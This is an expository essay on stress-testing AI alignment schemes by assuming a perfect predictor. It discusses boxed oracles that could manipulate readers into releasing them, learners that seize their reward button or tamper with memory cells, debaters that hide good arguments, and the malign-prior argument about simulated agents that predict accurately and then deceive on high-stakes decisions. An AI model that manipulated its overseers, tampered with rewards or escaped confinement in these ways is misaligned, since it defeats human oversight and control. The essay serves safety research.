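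Suppose, for illustration, that Δ is 200. An allowance of 0.1 bits per word would then cover the whole penalty within 2,000 words. More human data barely helps. It uses up some of the simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the supply shrinks extraordinarily slowly. In 2024 they judged existing systems too weak to fail in exactly this way, so the safety of those systems depended partly on their weakness. Their proposed fix is to use, as the base model, an imitator that asks for help.

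### A question-answerer in a box

Another popular idea is to lock a powerful AI in a secure computer and let it only answer questions. Researchers call such a system an oracle, though it is unrelated to reflective oracles. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the greatest possible reward. A perfect planner picks that answer, so confinement alone fails the test even if the AI cannot break out of the computer.

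A low-bandwidth oracle may choose its answer only from a fixed list, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange. If no answer on the list leads to the oracle's release, making the oracle more intelligent can't add one that does. The scheme passes the test only if the oracle is confined to the list.

The assumption is easy to break by accident. Suppose the designers are confident that any five-bit message is safe but need a ten-bit answer, so they ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe messages, but together they can produce 1,024 combinations that nobody has vetted. If the designers can't check and reward the first half before running the second oracle, the two may earn more reward by jointly composing a dangerous message. A single oracle that maximises its total reward over many questions could do the same,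 so each answer's reward has to be determined separately.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design doesn't limit how much the oracle can say, but rewards it only when nobody reads its answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody ever reads it, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. Manipulating readers therefore can't increase the reward. Safety now depends on the oracle being unable to manipulate the automatic scorer.

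The drawback is that the oracle predicts a world in which nobody sees its prediction. In a small experiment, a neural network forecast the profits of fictional companies, and publishing a forecast changed the result. For example, a company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. The network's error went to zero on the unread forecasts but not on the published ones. A perfect predictor would have the same gap, because it would be rewarded for predicting what happens when nobody sees the forecast.

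Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, put a human operator in a sealed room with the computer. Opening the door ends the episode, and the AI cares only about reward from the current episode, so that reward is fixed before the operator can affect the outside world. They argue that the AI would therefore keep doing its task "even if it became omniscient".

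They also noticed a gap in this argument. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, which somebody could alter after the door opens. In one model of the world, the reward is whatever the operator gave, while in another it is whatever the cell ends up containing. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit the past perfectly, so better prediction of the actual data can't distinguish them. An AI that used the memory-cell model might trick the operator into starting something outside that leads to tampering.

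Their remedy is to penalise models for the memory they use during an episode. They hope that a model which tracks the outside world during the episode needs more memory than one which tracks only the room. Assuming this holds for all sufficiently accurate models, they prove that a severe enough penalty makes it very likely that the AI eventually settles on harmless models, but the proof doesn't cover the period before it does.

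### Repairing a scheme that fails

Once the fourth step has identified the limitation, designers can try to redesign the scheme so that it no longer depends on that limitation. For example, Yudkowsky moves from a scheme in which programmers have a pause button to one in which the AI itself pauses on unapproved gains in capability. Under the second scheme, a slow response from the programmers causes a delay rather than a possible loss of control.

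He makes a similar contrast between blacklisting and whitelisting plans. With a blacklist, designers forbid the features of bad plans they know about, and the planner may use everything else. With a whitelist, they approve certain kinds of plan, and the planner may use only those and their very close relatives. A better planner keeps finding options that the blacklist doesn't cover, but it still can't use anything outside the whitelist.

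In the reward-button example, suppose the whitelist contains 10,000 plans, chosen so carelessly that each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the signal, the same as plans in general. The chance that the list contains a corrupting plan is about 1%, whether the planner considers ten million plans or a billion. Proper vetting should lower it. The drawback is that excellent new plans also have to wait for approval. If a learned component decides which plans count as close relatives of the approved ones, the designers have to add that component to the list from the test's first step and run the test again.

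In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) develop a version of the self-pausing repair for an agent that already uses Solomonoff induction. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers have it treat a terrible reward of −*L* as possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent becomes confident that −*L* won't occur while things go on as before. When something simple happens for the first time, though, it can't rule out that this will bring −*L* from then on. If the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, either a human or another AI, takes over. With *L* at 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is always enough to trigger the handover.

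If *L* is large enough, the agent's own planner provably never causes a given simple event before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the shortest description of the event doubles the required *L*. The upper bound on how often the agent hands over to a mentor also grows in proportion to *L*, so protection against complicated catastrophes could require a great many handovers. The agent is also as wary of good surprises as of bad ones, which prevents it from achieving some things that its mentors can't.

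The predictor is ideal to begin with, so the proof already covers the second step of the test for that component. The proof still relies on the mentors never causing the catastrophe themselves, and on the catastrophe having a short description. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out a problem they haven't solved. The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

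## Why should failure with an impossible predictor count against a real scheme?

Nobody will ever run Solomonoff induction, so a scheme that fails only with a perfect predictor will never fail in exactly that way. The failure matters only if it is evidence about the predictors people will build. Researchers have several reasons to think it is. Some of these justify testing a finished scheme, while others justify only a way of choosing research problems.

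### Rare triggers and ordinary bugs

Yudkowsky imagines NASA discovering that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. The engineers would call this a major bug even if the next such alignment were a century away, because correct code never blows up the rocket, wherever the planets are. The crash shows that the code handles some general case wrongly.

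The reward button has a fault of this kind. The learner pursues button presses instead of useful work, whether it is weak or strong. Something much more ordinary than perfect prediction, such as a wiring diagram in the training data, could expose the fault. The comparison with NASA works only if the extreme case and the ordinary ones share a fault, so the tester has to find the fault first.

NASA also knows when the planets will line up. Designers have no such timetable for what an AI will learn to do, and Yudkowsky argues that they can't confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. If a scheme is safe only while the AI doesn't know some fact or can't carry out some plan, its safety depends on a guess about what the AI knows and can do.

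Even a simple search can prove such a guess wrong. *MIRI's Approach* (2015) describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on evolution, to design an oscillating circuit. One resulting circuit didn't use the board's capacitors, which human designers consider essential. Instead, it used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the algorithm on a simulated board that left out radio waves would not have revealed this possibility. The result shows how easily a designer's list of possibilities can be incomplete, though one circuit doesn't prove that every assumed limit will fail.

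Garrabrant's more direct reason for caring about scaled-up systems is that he expects people to build them. He thinks AI is very early on a logistic curve, where growth accelerates before levelling off. If he is right, the perfect predictor is a rough stand-in for real successors of today's predictors. A commenter on his post warned that properties that seem independent of scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude. That is a reason not to trust a scheme just because it has worked so far. It also limits the test, because failure with a perfect predictor doesn't show whether problems start with the next generation of models or at a million times their scale.

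### If prediction is cheap

johnswentworth makes a different argument, about which problems deserve attention. Somebody planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles doesn't worry about petrol stations, because they are everywhere. With an electric car, the same person might plan the whole route around charging points. He thinks computing power and data are becoming as easy to find as petrol, so researchers can treat predictive power as cheap. Failures that better prediction would fix are the easy ones, and those that survive unlimited prediction are the hard ones.

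The party-planning assistant has one failure of each kind. A better predictor would stop it misjudging the user's ratings, but wouldn't stop it choosing a plan that the user rates highly and then doesn't enjoy.

johnswentworth finds the same pattern in commercial data science. Once somebody has turned a client's problem into prediction on a dataset, there are plenty of algorithms to try. The hard part is getting to that point, and few clients arrive with a problem that needs only prediction and with the right data to hand.

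His argument is weaker where data are scarce for reasons money can't fix. Nobody can collect records of how people behave in situations that have never arisen, however cheap storage and computing become. A scheme whose only flaw is that it needs such records would look easy by his standard but might still be very hard to make work.

### Problems that a bigger computer wouldn't solve

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Unbounded analysis* argues that if nobody can write a program that solves a problem even on an impossibly large computer, then people are confused about what solving it involves. His example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, while no move in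 chess determines the next.

In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every possible sequence of legal moves. The rules on draws make this search finite, but no real computer could complete it. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Poe was in a worse position than Shannon, because he lacked the idea of a search tree and faster machinery would not have given it to him.

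MIRI used this standard to choose its research problems. One example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. For tasks that come with a score, a brute-force method exists. The computer considers every program, up to some length, that might be producing the scores, discards those that don't fit the evidence, and takes the actions that the rest predict will score best. It never needs to look inside the programs. To make diamond, however, it would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and find them again after replacing that model with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons. In 2015, MIRI wrote that nobody knew how to program this even by brute force.

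The brute-force method for scored tasks also has a safety problem. MIRI assumes that the scores come from an indestructible box. With an ordinary box, the highest-scoring plan would probably be to open it and make it always give the top score, which is the reward-button failure again.

An exact specification makes such failures hard to dismiss. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff induction with exhaustive planning, was the first complete specification of such an agent. Yudkowsky notes that when critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant a different design.

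He also warns that an idealisation can remove the difficulty it was meant to expose. For example, an AI could easily decide whether to approve a successor it has designed if it could simulate that successor exactly. But exact simulation requires the AI to be larger than its successor, and the interesting successors are at least as capable as the original. Perfect predictors carry the same risk. If the difficulty lies in learning what a user wants, assuming a predictor that already has this information will make any scheme look good.

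### Being allowed a perfect predictor, and having to survive one

The argument that prediction takes little compute and the argument from chess are both about relaxed problems. Relaxing a problem means dropping one of its constraints, solving what is left, and using the answer as a guide to the original. In a relaxed alignment problem, the designer is allowed to use a perfect predictor. A stress test, such as the four-step test described earlier, instead requires an existing scheme to stay safe when it is given a perfect predictor.

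The relaxed problem can never be harder than the original. Let *R* be the set of schemes people could run with real resources, and *R*⁺ the set they could run with unlimited ones. Since nobody has to use the extra resources, *R*⁺ includes everything in *R*, and any safe scheme in *R* also solves the relaxed problem. So if nothing in *R*⁺ is safe, nothing in *R* is safe either. johnswentworth concludes that whenever a relaxed problem seems harder than the original, somebody has made a mistake.

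A stress test adds a requirement instead of removing one. For example, a reward-button learner might have a predictor too weak to predict that the learner could seize the button, and designers who will never upgrade that predictor. This scheme solves the original problem in a modest way. It also solves the relaxed problem, because the designers may keep their weak predictor. It fails the stress test, which requires them to replace it with an idealised one.

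| | Relaxed problem | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect predictor is | allowed | compulsory |
| The subject is | the problem | one particular scheme |
| Failure means | nobody yet knows how to solve the problem, even in principle | the scheme relies on a weakness of its predictor |
| Success means | researchers have a starting point for a practical scheme | the scheme doesn't rely on that weakness |

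Alex Turner gives an example of relaxation in *Problem relaxation as a tactic* (2020). In 2018 he wanted to measure an AI's harmful impact on the world, so that training could penalise it. Assuming infinite computing power didn't help, and neither did assuming that the AI had a perfect model of the world. Then he assumed that he could write down exactly what people value. It then seemed almost obvious to him that harmful impact is a fall in how well those values could be achieved. Nobody can write down what people value, so he dropped that assumption and penalised changes in how well many different goals could be achieved. He acknowledges that the resulting method has loopholes. The idealisation helped him find the method, but he never required it to work given infinite computing power.

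Relaxing a problem can make it harder if the scheme also has to be competitive. Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, imagines a magic box that finds the highest-scoring string of *n* bits using only as much computation as scoring *n* strings. For 100 bits, that is equivalent to 100 evaluations instead of about 10³⁰. A designer may use the box, but so may a rival who doesn't care about alignment. The rival needs it only twice, once to find a program that predicts the AI's sensor data and rewards, and once to find a policy that earns high reward. An aligned AI has to match the result with almost as little computation. Christiano's favoured approach at the time, iterated amplification, builds an AI in many steps, with each version helping to supervise the next. It might need many uses of the box and so fall behind.

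The box therefore gives the designer more options but also raises the standard those options have to meet. For this reason, Christiano would treat a proof that nobody can align the box as only slightly bad news for machine learning, whose gradual training may be easier to align. In the comments, researcher Wei Dai suggested first looking for an aligned design without requiring it to be competitive. If people couldn't find one, he thought, that would be fairly strong evidence that a competitive aligned design is impossible or beyond their abilities. Christiano preferred to loosen the requirement rather than drop it, because he expected the difficulties without it to be rather different.

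### Failures that belong to one algorithm

Discussing the malign prior, John_Maxwell worried that some failures may be quirks of one ideal algorithm. johnswentworth replied that designers needn't use that algorithm. That answer works for relaxed problems, where designers choose their own tools. In a stress test, however, the tester chooses the predictor, and a scheme might fail because of that predictor's peculiarities. A simple precaution is to repeat the test with a different ideal predictor. The reward button fails with both Solomonoff induction and an exact model of physics, because both correctly predict that seizing the button works. If a scheme failed only with Solomonoff induction, whether that counted against it would depend on whether trained predictors share the feature that caused the failure.

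Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued for a stronger link between ideal and real systems in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), a reply to experts who had assessed MIRI's papers for a possible funder. One expert had doubted that real AI systems would run into the logical paradoxes MIRI studied, because they would reason by rules of thumb. Soares replied that rules of thumb probably won't work too well if they approximate something that wouldn't work.

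That is plausible when the ideal fails because its reasoning is defective, but much less so when it fails because it is too capable. A reward-button learner with a poor predictor approximates one with a perfect predictor, yet it behaves better.

Another reviewer doubted that behaviour in the limit was the right concern, and asked instead whether a fixed system behaves reasonably. A system guaranteed to reason well eventually might, on a finite budget, assign certainty to something it hasn't proved. Conversely, a system could be safe even if it never learns some pattern, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. Soares agreed that fixed systems were worth studying, but thought other researchers were already well placed to do it. He thought he and the reviewer disagreed because he was more pessimistic about building systems that scale up safely without a principled understanding of how they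 reason. Still, the reviewer's example shows that good behaviour in the limit isn't evidence enough that a system is safe today.

### Which reasons for assuming the worst apply?

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people assume the worst for several reasons and often confuse them. Each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a failure is far-fetched.

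One reason is that something is optimising against you. Suppose ten clever people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks. Even if very few possible actions would be disastrous, the checkers aren't safe, because the AI is looking for those few. This argument supports testing with an impossible predictor whenever a scheme contains a planner that searches for high scores, since the planner will find whatever the predictor reveals.

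It doesn't apply in the same way to training, which may produce a bad model but isn't aimed at producing one. Shlegeris notes that if half the models training could produce were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half. So a critic has to show that some predictor with a perfect training score would behave terribly on unfamiliar inputs, and also argue that training is likely to produce such a predictor.

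Another reason is generality, which Shlegeris illustrates with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is usually false, because a method that defeats such an eavesdropper will also defeat a less attentive one. In *My research methodology*, Christiano similarly wants methods that prevent strategic deception however the facts about neural networks turn out.

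This is the best general argument for the test, but predictors don't quite fit the analogy. A predictor can become more dangerous when it predicts less well, unlike an eavesdropper who reads fewer messages. For example, Garrabrant's system that predicts what humans would approve of may choose good actions if its predictions are perfect but bizarre ones if they are poor. So a scheme that works with a perfect predictor may still fail with a mediocre one. The argument from generality also has a limit, because Shlegeris would stop defending a pessimistic assumption if somebody convinced him that it made the problem impossible.

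People may also work on bad scenarios because their work makes the most difference there. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve as alignment research progresses, the benefit of a little more progress is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. That product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the same progress helps about 25 times as much at 50%. Optimists should therefore concentrate on cases that are worse than they expect, and pessimists on cases that are better. This can justify studying very capable predictors, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular scheme is safe.

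Shlegeris also describes eliminating many individually unlikely failures, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels training data. A hundred independent failures with a 1% chance each would leave a 63% chance of at least one. Yudkowsky's rocket engineers could cite this cumulative risk as a reason to fix their code. That reason is persuasive when the repair is easy, but less so when the repair would badly weaken the scheme.

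Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on the possibility that they will. Garrabrant's forecast answers the first question and the cryptographer's reason answers the second, so someone who rejects the forecast can still have a good reason to run the test.

### Safety methods that improve with compute

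*The Sweet Lesson* (2025), by Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of the alignment research organisation Timaeus, gives a more practical reason for studying the limit. The title refers to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Hoogland concludes that safety methods should also improve with computing power. For example, a longer debate between two AIs should give developers more confidence that training rewards honesty. If developers plan to keep adding computing power to such a method, they should want to know how it would behave in the limit.

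More computing power isn't enough. A commenter on Hoogland's post pointed out that when an AI trains against a learned reward model, its score keeps rising while its true performance eventually falls. More training then brings the system closer to a bad limit.

Hoogland borrows a division of labour from a talk by Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Theorists work out what a method does in the limit, given enough resources and some simplifying assumptions, and experimenters check whether those conditions hold in practice, for example whether training has converged.

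Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply this to an AI that does research inside an AI company and learns through debate. The theoretical claim is that at an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing strategy, the AI gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. The empirical claim is that training has reached such an equilibrium. Training may fail to reach one if, for example, the AI deliberately avoids using a good counterargument so that training won't reinforce it. The developers must also show that the error rate stays low during use and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, partly because nobody knows how to rule out the AI deliberately avoiding good arguments.

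Their example also shows that the choice of limit matters. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power can lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on extremely hard questions. But a real debater who is dishonest can exploit an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Debaters with unlimited computing power would find the flaw, so the idealisation hides the problem. Buhl and colleagues therefore require honesty to be the best strategy for debaters with realistic limits too.

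Experiments alone have the opposite weakness. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving said that models' debates break down after a few turns, and that he doesn't expect this of a superintelligent system. Today's experiments therefore don't cover the case he is most worried about, but a mathematical model could.

Clark (2026) reported in the June newsletter *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK institute and Timaeus were founding a nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Irving and Hoogland are among the founders. Resolution wants to prove that training methods become safe in the limit under stated assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. In its launch post, it accepts that the assumptions may never strictly hold, and that a safe equilibrium is useless if practical training can't reach it. There is little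 to approximate so far. Irving said in the interview that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any of the methods by which AIs help supervise stronger AIs would work.

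## Is a perfect predictor itself safe to build on?

In most of the examples so far, the perfect predictor has been the one safe part of the scheme. The party-planning assistant's predictions are all correct, and it fails because of what it does with them. But in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that Solomonoff induction might itself be dangerous. It considers every possible program, some programs contain intelligent agents, and some of those agents might try to take control of its predictions.

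According to the malign prior argument, a perfect predictor's prior may be malign. The prior is the set of weights the predictor gives to programs before it sees any data. It is malign if agents who want to mislead the predictor's users hold a large share of the weight when an important decision comes up. If the argument is right, a scheme could fail the test because of the predictor alone, however sensibly the designers use its output.

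### How agents inside a program could control a prediction

Suppose a Solomonoff predictor has to forecast what a particular person will type next. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes several kinds of program that could do this. One simulates the person and the room they are in. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and reads off what the person types. The second program may well be shorter than the first, because a universe can have simple laws and a simple starting state, and Solomonoff induction doesn't penalise long running times. A third kind of program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and copy out what the person types.

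The malign prior argument says that this third kind could end up with much of the weight. It has five premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of the inhabitants discover that their universe has simple laws, and realise that it therefore carries weight with anyone who uses Solomonoff induction.
3. They want influence over other universes, and they can control the places in their own universe from which a short program would read its output.
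4. They use those places to output accurate predictions of another universe's data, so their program keeps its weight.
5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they output whatever will lead to the decision they want.

Xu makes rough estimates for the first premise using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In the most favourable programming language, its rules fit into about 6 bytes. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes to say which cell to read and how often. That makes 16 bytes, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. He guesses that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, so any program that fits the data would have to be long, and describing a universe with agents in it would take up very little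 of that length. He says he is no expert on starting patterns, and nobody has found one that produces intelligent life.

The fourth premise is more surprising, because the agents' program has to compete with one that simulates our universe. But that program must also specify one keyboard out of everything in the universe, which takes a lot of bits. The agents' program needs fewer bits for this, because the agents ignore all the places where nobody is using a prediction to decide anything. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those where the predictor's programming language makes the agents' own universe easy to describe. He also guesses that only one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them. Together, these guesses give the agents an advantage of 10⁹ to 10¹², or roughly 30 to 40 bits.

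The change of behaviour in the last premise doesn't make the program any longer. The reward-seeking programs in Cohen and colleagues' result need extra bits to specify the switch, but here the program only has to specify a universe. As Xu points out, the universe's inhabitants come up with the plan to be accurate and then deceive, so the program doesn't have to specify it.

Whether the agents succeed depends on the difference between two program lengths. If the shortest honest program has *h* bits and the agents' has *a* bits, and both have predicted the data equally well, the odds in favour of the agents are 2^(*h* − *a*). If their program is 10 bits shorter, it has 99.9% of the weight the two programs share. If it is 40 bits longer, it has about a trillionth, and their lie hardly changes the forecast. Nobody can calculate either length, and a guess like Xu's 30 to 40 bits is large enough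 by itself to determine whether they succeed.

### Could the agents do it?

One objection is that most of the simplest output appears long before any agents evolve who could control it. In the Game of Life, that output is a single cell read from the first moment onwards. Xu gives Christiano's answer that the honest program has the same problem. It can't start reading at the beginning of the universe either, because the person it has to predict starts typing billions of years later. So the agents' program only has to be simple compared with others that predict equally well.

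The agents would also never learn whether they had picked the right place, because a program's output leaves no trace inside the universe it simulates. They could hedge by sending the same message through many places at once. Many programs would still read from somewhere else, but the agents' chosen places need only be easier for a program to read from than one arbitrary keyboard.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, raises a more basic difficulty. The agents are supposed to search for universes where somebody uses Solomonoff induction and work out which lies would be useful there. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the agents live inside a computer program, so they can't simulate anybody who uses it, even though it would give them weight. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical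 method would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it outputs anything is extremely slow. The agents would therefore have almost no weight in the predictors they could study.

Timing is also a problem if the predictor considers the agents' own universe. A full simulation of the predictor then contains a copy of that universe, and the copy runs more slowly than the original. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when somebody reads the agents' output, that moment is already in the agents' past.

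A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. An expert on a government panel can guess how ministers will choose between advisers, and adjust their behaviour to suit, without building a copy of the government. The commenter also defended idealisations in general, because theorists often work out an ideal case and then correct for the largest differences from reality. nostalgebraist answered that this works only if small departures from the ideal have small effects. A model of air with no viscosity leaves out the thin layer of slowed air next to an aircraft's wing, so it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however small the real viscosity is. nostalgebraist suspects the malign prior argument has the same defect, since it treats agents who can only approximate the predictor as if they could compute it exactly.

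### Would they want to, and would the predictor believe them?

Agents from different universes would want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with program length that a single simple universe could dominate any given decision. Even if a hundred universes were evenly matched, each could try to influence a given decision with a probability of 1% and otherwise leave it to the others.

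Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, lists other conditions the manipulation would require. The manipulators' universe must be simple, and life must evolve in it fairly early, because specifying a very late moment takes more bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have enormous computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with rivals they can't easily simulate. The universe they target must be computable, and its predictor must be able to reason about the manipulators' universe.

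Wyeth, who also worked on the limit-computable oracles described earlier, used to reject the argument outright. He thought Solomonoff induction was good reasoning, so if it gave serious weight to being in a simulation, people should too. He changed his mind when he saw that the predictor's prior doesn't build in the fact that it runs on a computer. Under that prior, its data could just as easily come from the middle of a star. Being attached to a robot when people are about to make a decision therefore looks like a remarkable coincidence, which a universe full of agents who seek out such moments would explain. There is no such coincidence for a person who knows that predictors run on computers and that people build computers to help with decisions. Wyeth now thinks the argument isn't obviously wrong, but he still guesses that the prior isn't malign "in practice".

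Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks the danger extends well beyond Solomonoff induction. In a review under Xu's post, she names three ingredients: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the predictor's own observations rather than about the world as a whole, and enough intelligence to work out what the inhabitants of other universes would probably want. The predictor can reason about those universes in general terms, so it doesn't have to simulate them in detail. If she is right, John_Maxwell is wrong to suspect that this failure is specific to one ideal algorithm. Kosoy calls the assumption that a real predictor would never work out such things "very dangerous" because "it is not robust to scale".

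Another commenter doubted that an intelligent reasoner would fall for this, since intelligent people don't. Kosoy answered that the argument persuades only somebody in the right position, because manipulators have good reason to simulate an AI whose advice will decide the fate of a civilisation but very little reason to simulate someone without such influence.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, retells this as a story that doesn't mention programs. Humanity asks an honest, superintelligent question-answerer whether its president, looking back in ten years, would be happier with having gone to war against some aliens or with having accepted their demands. Ordinary calculations favour war. But the machine reasons that such a moment happens once in reality and perhaps millions of times in simulations that take little compute,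 so it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that the likely simulators would have values closer to the aliens', and would show it a satisfied president only if humanity gave in. It therefore recommends giving in, based on its sincere best prediction of what it will observe.

Matolcsi mostly blames the question, because people asked for a probability when they cared about consequences. A decision in the real universe has much larger consequences than one in a simulation that uses little compute. Suppose there are a million simulated crises for every real one, and the real decision affects a billion times as much as each simulated one. The chance that a given crisis is real is about one in a million, but the real crisis accounts for 99.9% of what is at stake. A scheme that weighted its predictions by how much depends on them would therefore act almost as if it were certain to be in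 the real world.

Other proposed repairs change the predictor. A speed prior penalises programs for running time as well as length, which counts against programs that simulate a universe for billions of years before anyone in it makes a prediction. Xu reports a counterargument from Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, that a fast program might still find and run a slower one that is malign. Another proposal chooses the predictor's programming language according to precise historical data, so that nobody could prepare for that language without simulating the history exactly. Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, drops the part of each hypothesis that connects the laws of physics to the predictor's sensors. By her account, this removes the "astronomical advantage" of malign hypotheses but doesn't eliminate them.

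Many people who take the argument seriously doubt that it matters much in practice. Matolcsi thinks it probably won't matter in the real world, at least in the medium term, and LessWrong's index of the debate, *Malign Prior Arguments*, includes a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner titled *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* Xu accepts that the problem may be irrelevant in practice because the prior is hard to compute. But he adds that Christiano makes roughly the same argument about the implicit prior of neural networks, which is whatever makes training produce one network rather than another when both fit the data.

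### Outer aligned at optimum

Hubinger (2020) applies the argument to practical schemes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He asks two questions about the alignment of each proposal. The first, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that was really trying to achieve the training objective. The second, inner alignment, is whether the training process produces a model that is trying to achieve that objective and not something else. To make outer alignment precise, he calls an objective outer aligned at optimum if every model that performs perfectly on it is aligned. This is close to Garrabrant's check, but it covers all the perfect models, so the objective fails if even one of them is misaligned.

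Hubinger thought that imitative amplification would probably pass. In this version of Christiano's iterated amplification, a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person who can consult it. Perfect imitation leads to a huge tree of people consulting one another, and Hubinger hoped that the right people with the right instructions would make it safe. He was more pessimistic about two schemes built on prediction. In microscope AI, researchers train a predictor and then study its insides to learn what it has discovered, without acting on its outputs. In STEM AI, the model learns only science, engineering and mathematics, and not how to model people. Hubinger argued that a perfect predictor would have to do something like Solomonoff induction, whose prior is probably malign, so the prediction objective was probably misaligned.

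In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Lukas Finnveden (2021) objected that imitating a person just means predicting what they will do and then doing it, so if the malign prior makes prediction fail, imitation fails too. But he thought neither fails. Hubinger had defined perfect performance as the best possible score on every piece of data the model ever encounters, and Solomonoff induction doesn't achieve that. Its prior depends on the choice of programming language, and some choices lead to better predictions than others. The prior that scores best on all the data the model encounters can't be malign, because agents can gain influence only by making some prediction worse. For example, a model that answers every science question correctly can't manipulate anyone, because changing any answer would make it wrong.

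Finnveden concluded that the malign prior is a problem of inner alignment. Designers can't tell whether a model is perfect, because agents inside it could do well on all the training and test data and start to deceive only once people rely on it. This closely resembles the more familiar worry that training a neural network might produce a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well only until deployment.

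Hubinger seems to have held imitative amplification to a different standard from microscope AI and STEM AI. In a footnote, he says that imitative amplification leads to the tree of people only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. For microscope AI and STEM AI, his perfect predictor still had to generalise from limited data, which is why the malign prior was a concern. The malign prior is a reason to reject those two schemes only if data is limited, and in that case it threatens imitative amplification too.

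### What infinite data would fix

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a shorter argument in a comment under Finnveden's post. Solomonoff induction is a learning process, so its optimum is naturally the limit of infinite data. There, it isn't malign in the usual sense, whichever programming language it uses. The worry is that agents might take over after a finite amount of data and make the limit irrelevant.

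In a review of Xu's post, johnswentworth drew a similar conclusion from the error bound. With enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so malign agents lose their weight if they keep deceiving. He therefore thinks malign agents in the prior are a problem only if something also breaks this guarantee. One example is a world that responds to the predictor's output, since such a world is generally not computable.

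A commenter replied that the agents could tell the truth whenever somebody will check the answer, and deceive only on important decisions where no feedback comes. Suppose a government asks what would happen under each of two policies, and the agents falsely predict that the better one would be a disaster. The government picks the other policy, so nobody finds out that the prediction was false, and the agents' program loses no weight. The commenter saw no sign that a reflective oracle would help. johnswentworth liked this way of putting the problem. He said designers need to be able to tell which answer they want for any type of question that agents in the prior could recognise, so that they can include such questions in the training data.

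The disagreement came up again in 2025 under Wyeth's post. One commenter defended a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time, pointing out that its total error has a similar bound. Another answered that agents can stay well within the bound and choose when to make their errors, and said they might pay $400 for a convincing explanation of how such bounds rule this out. The second commenter is right that the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur.

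### What is the right answer to a question nobody has asked?

Finnveden assumes in reply that there is a fact about what a perfect model would output. This is true for chess, because a computer can check who won, but it is much less clear for a language model. GPT-3 learned from internet text, but people can give it far more prompts than the internet contains, and most of those prompts have no true continuation to compare with its answer.

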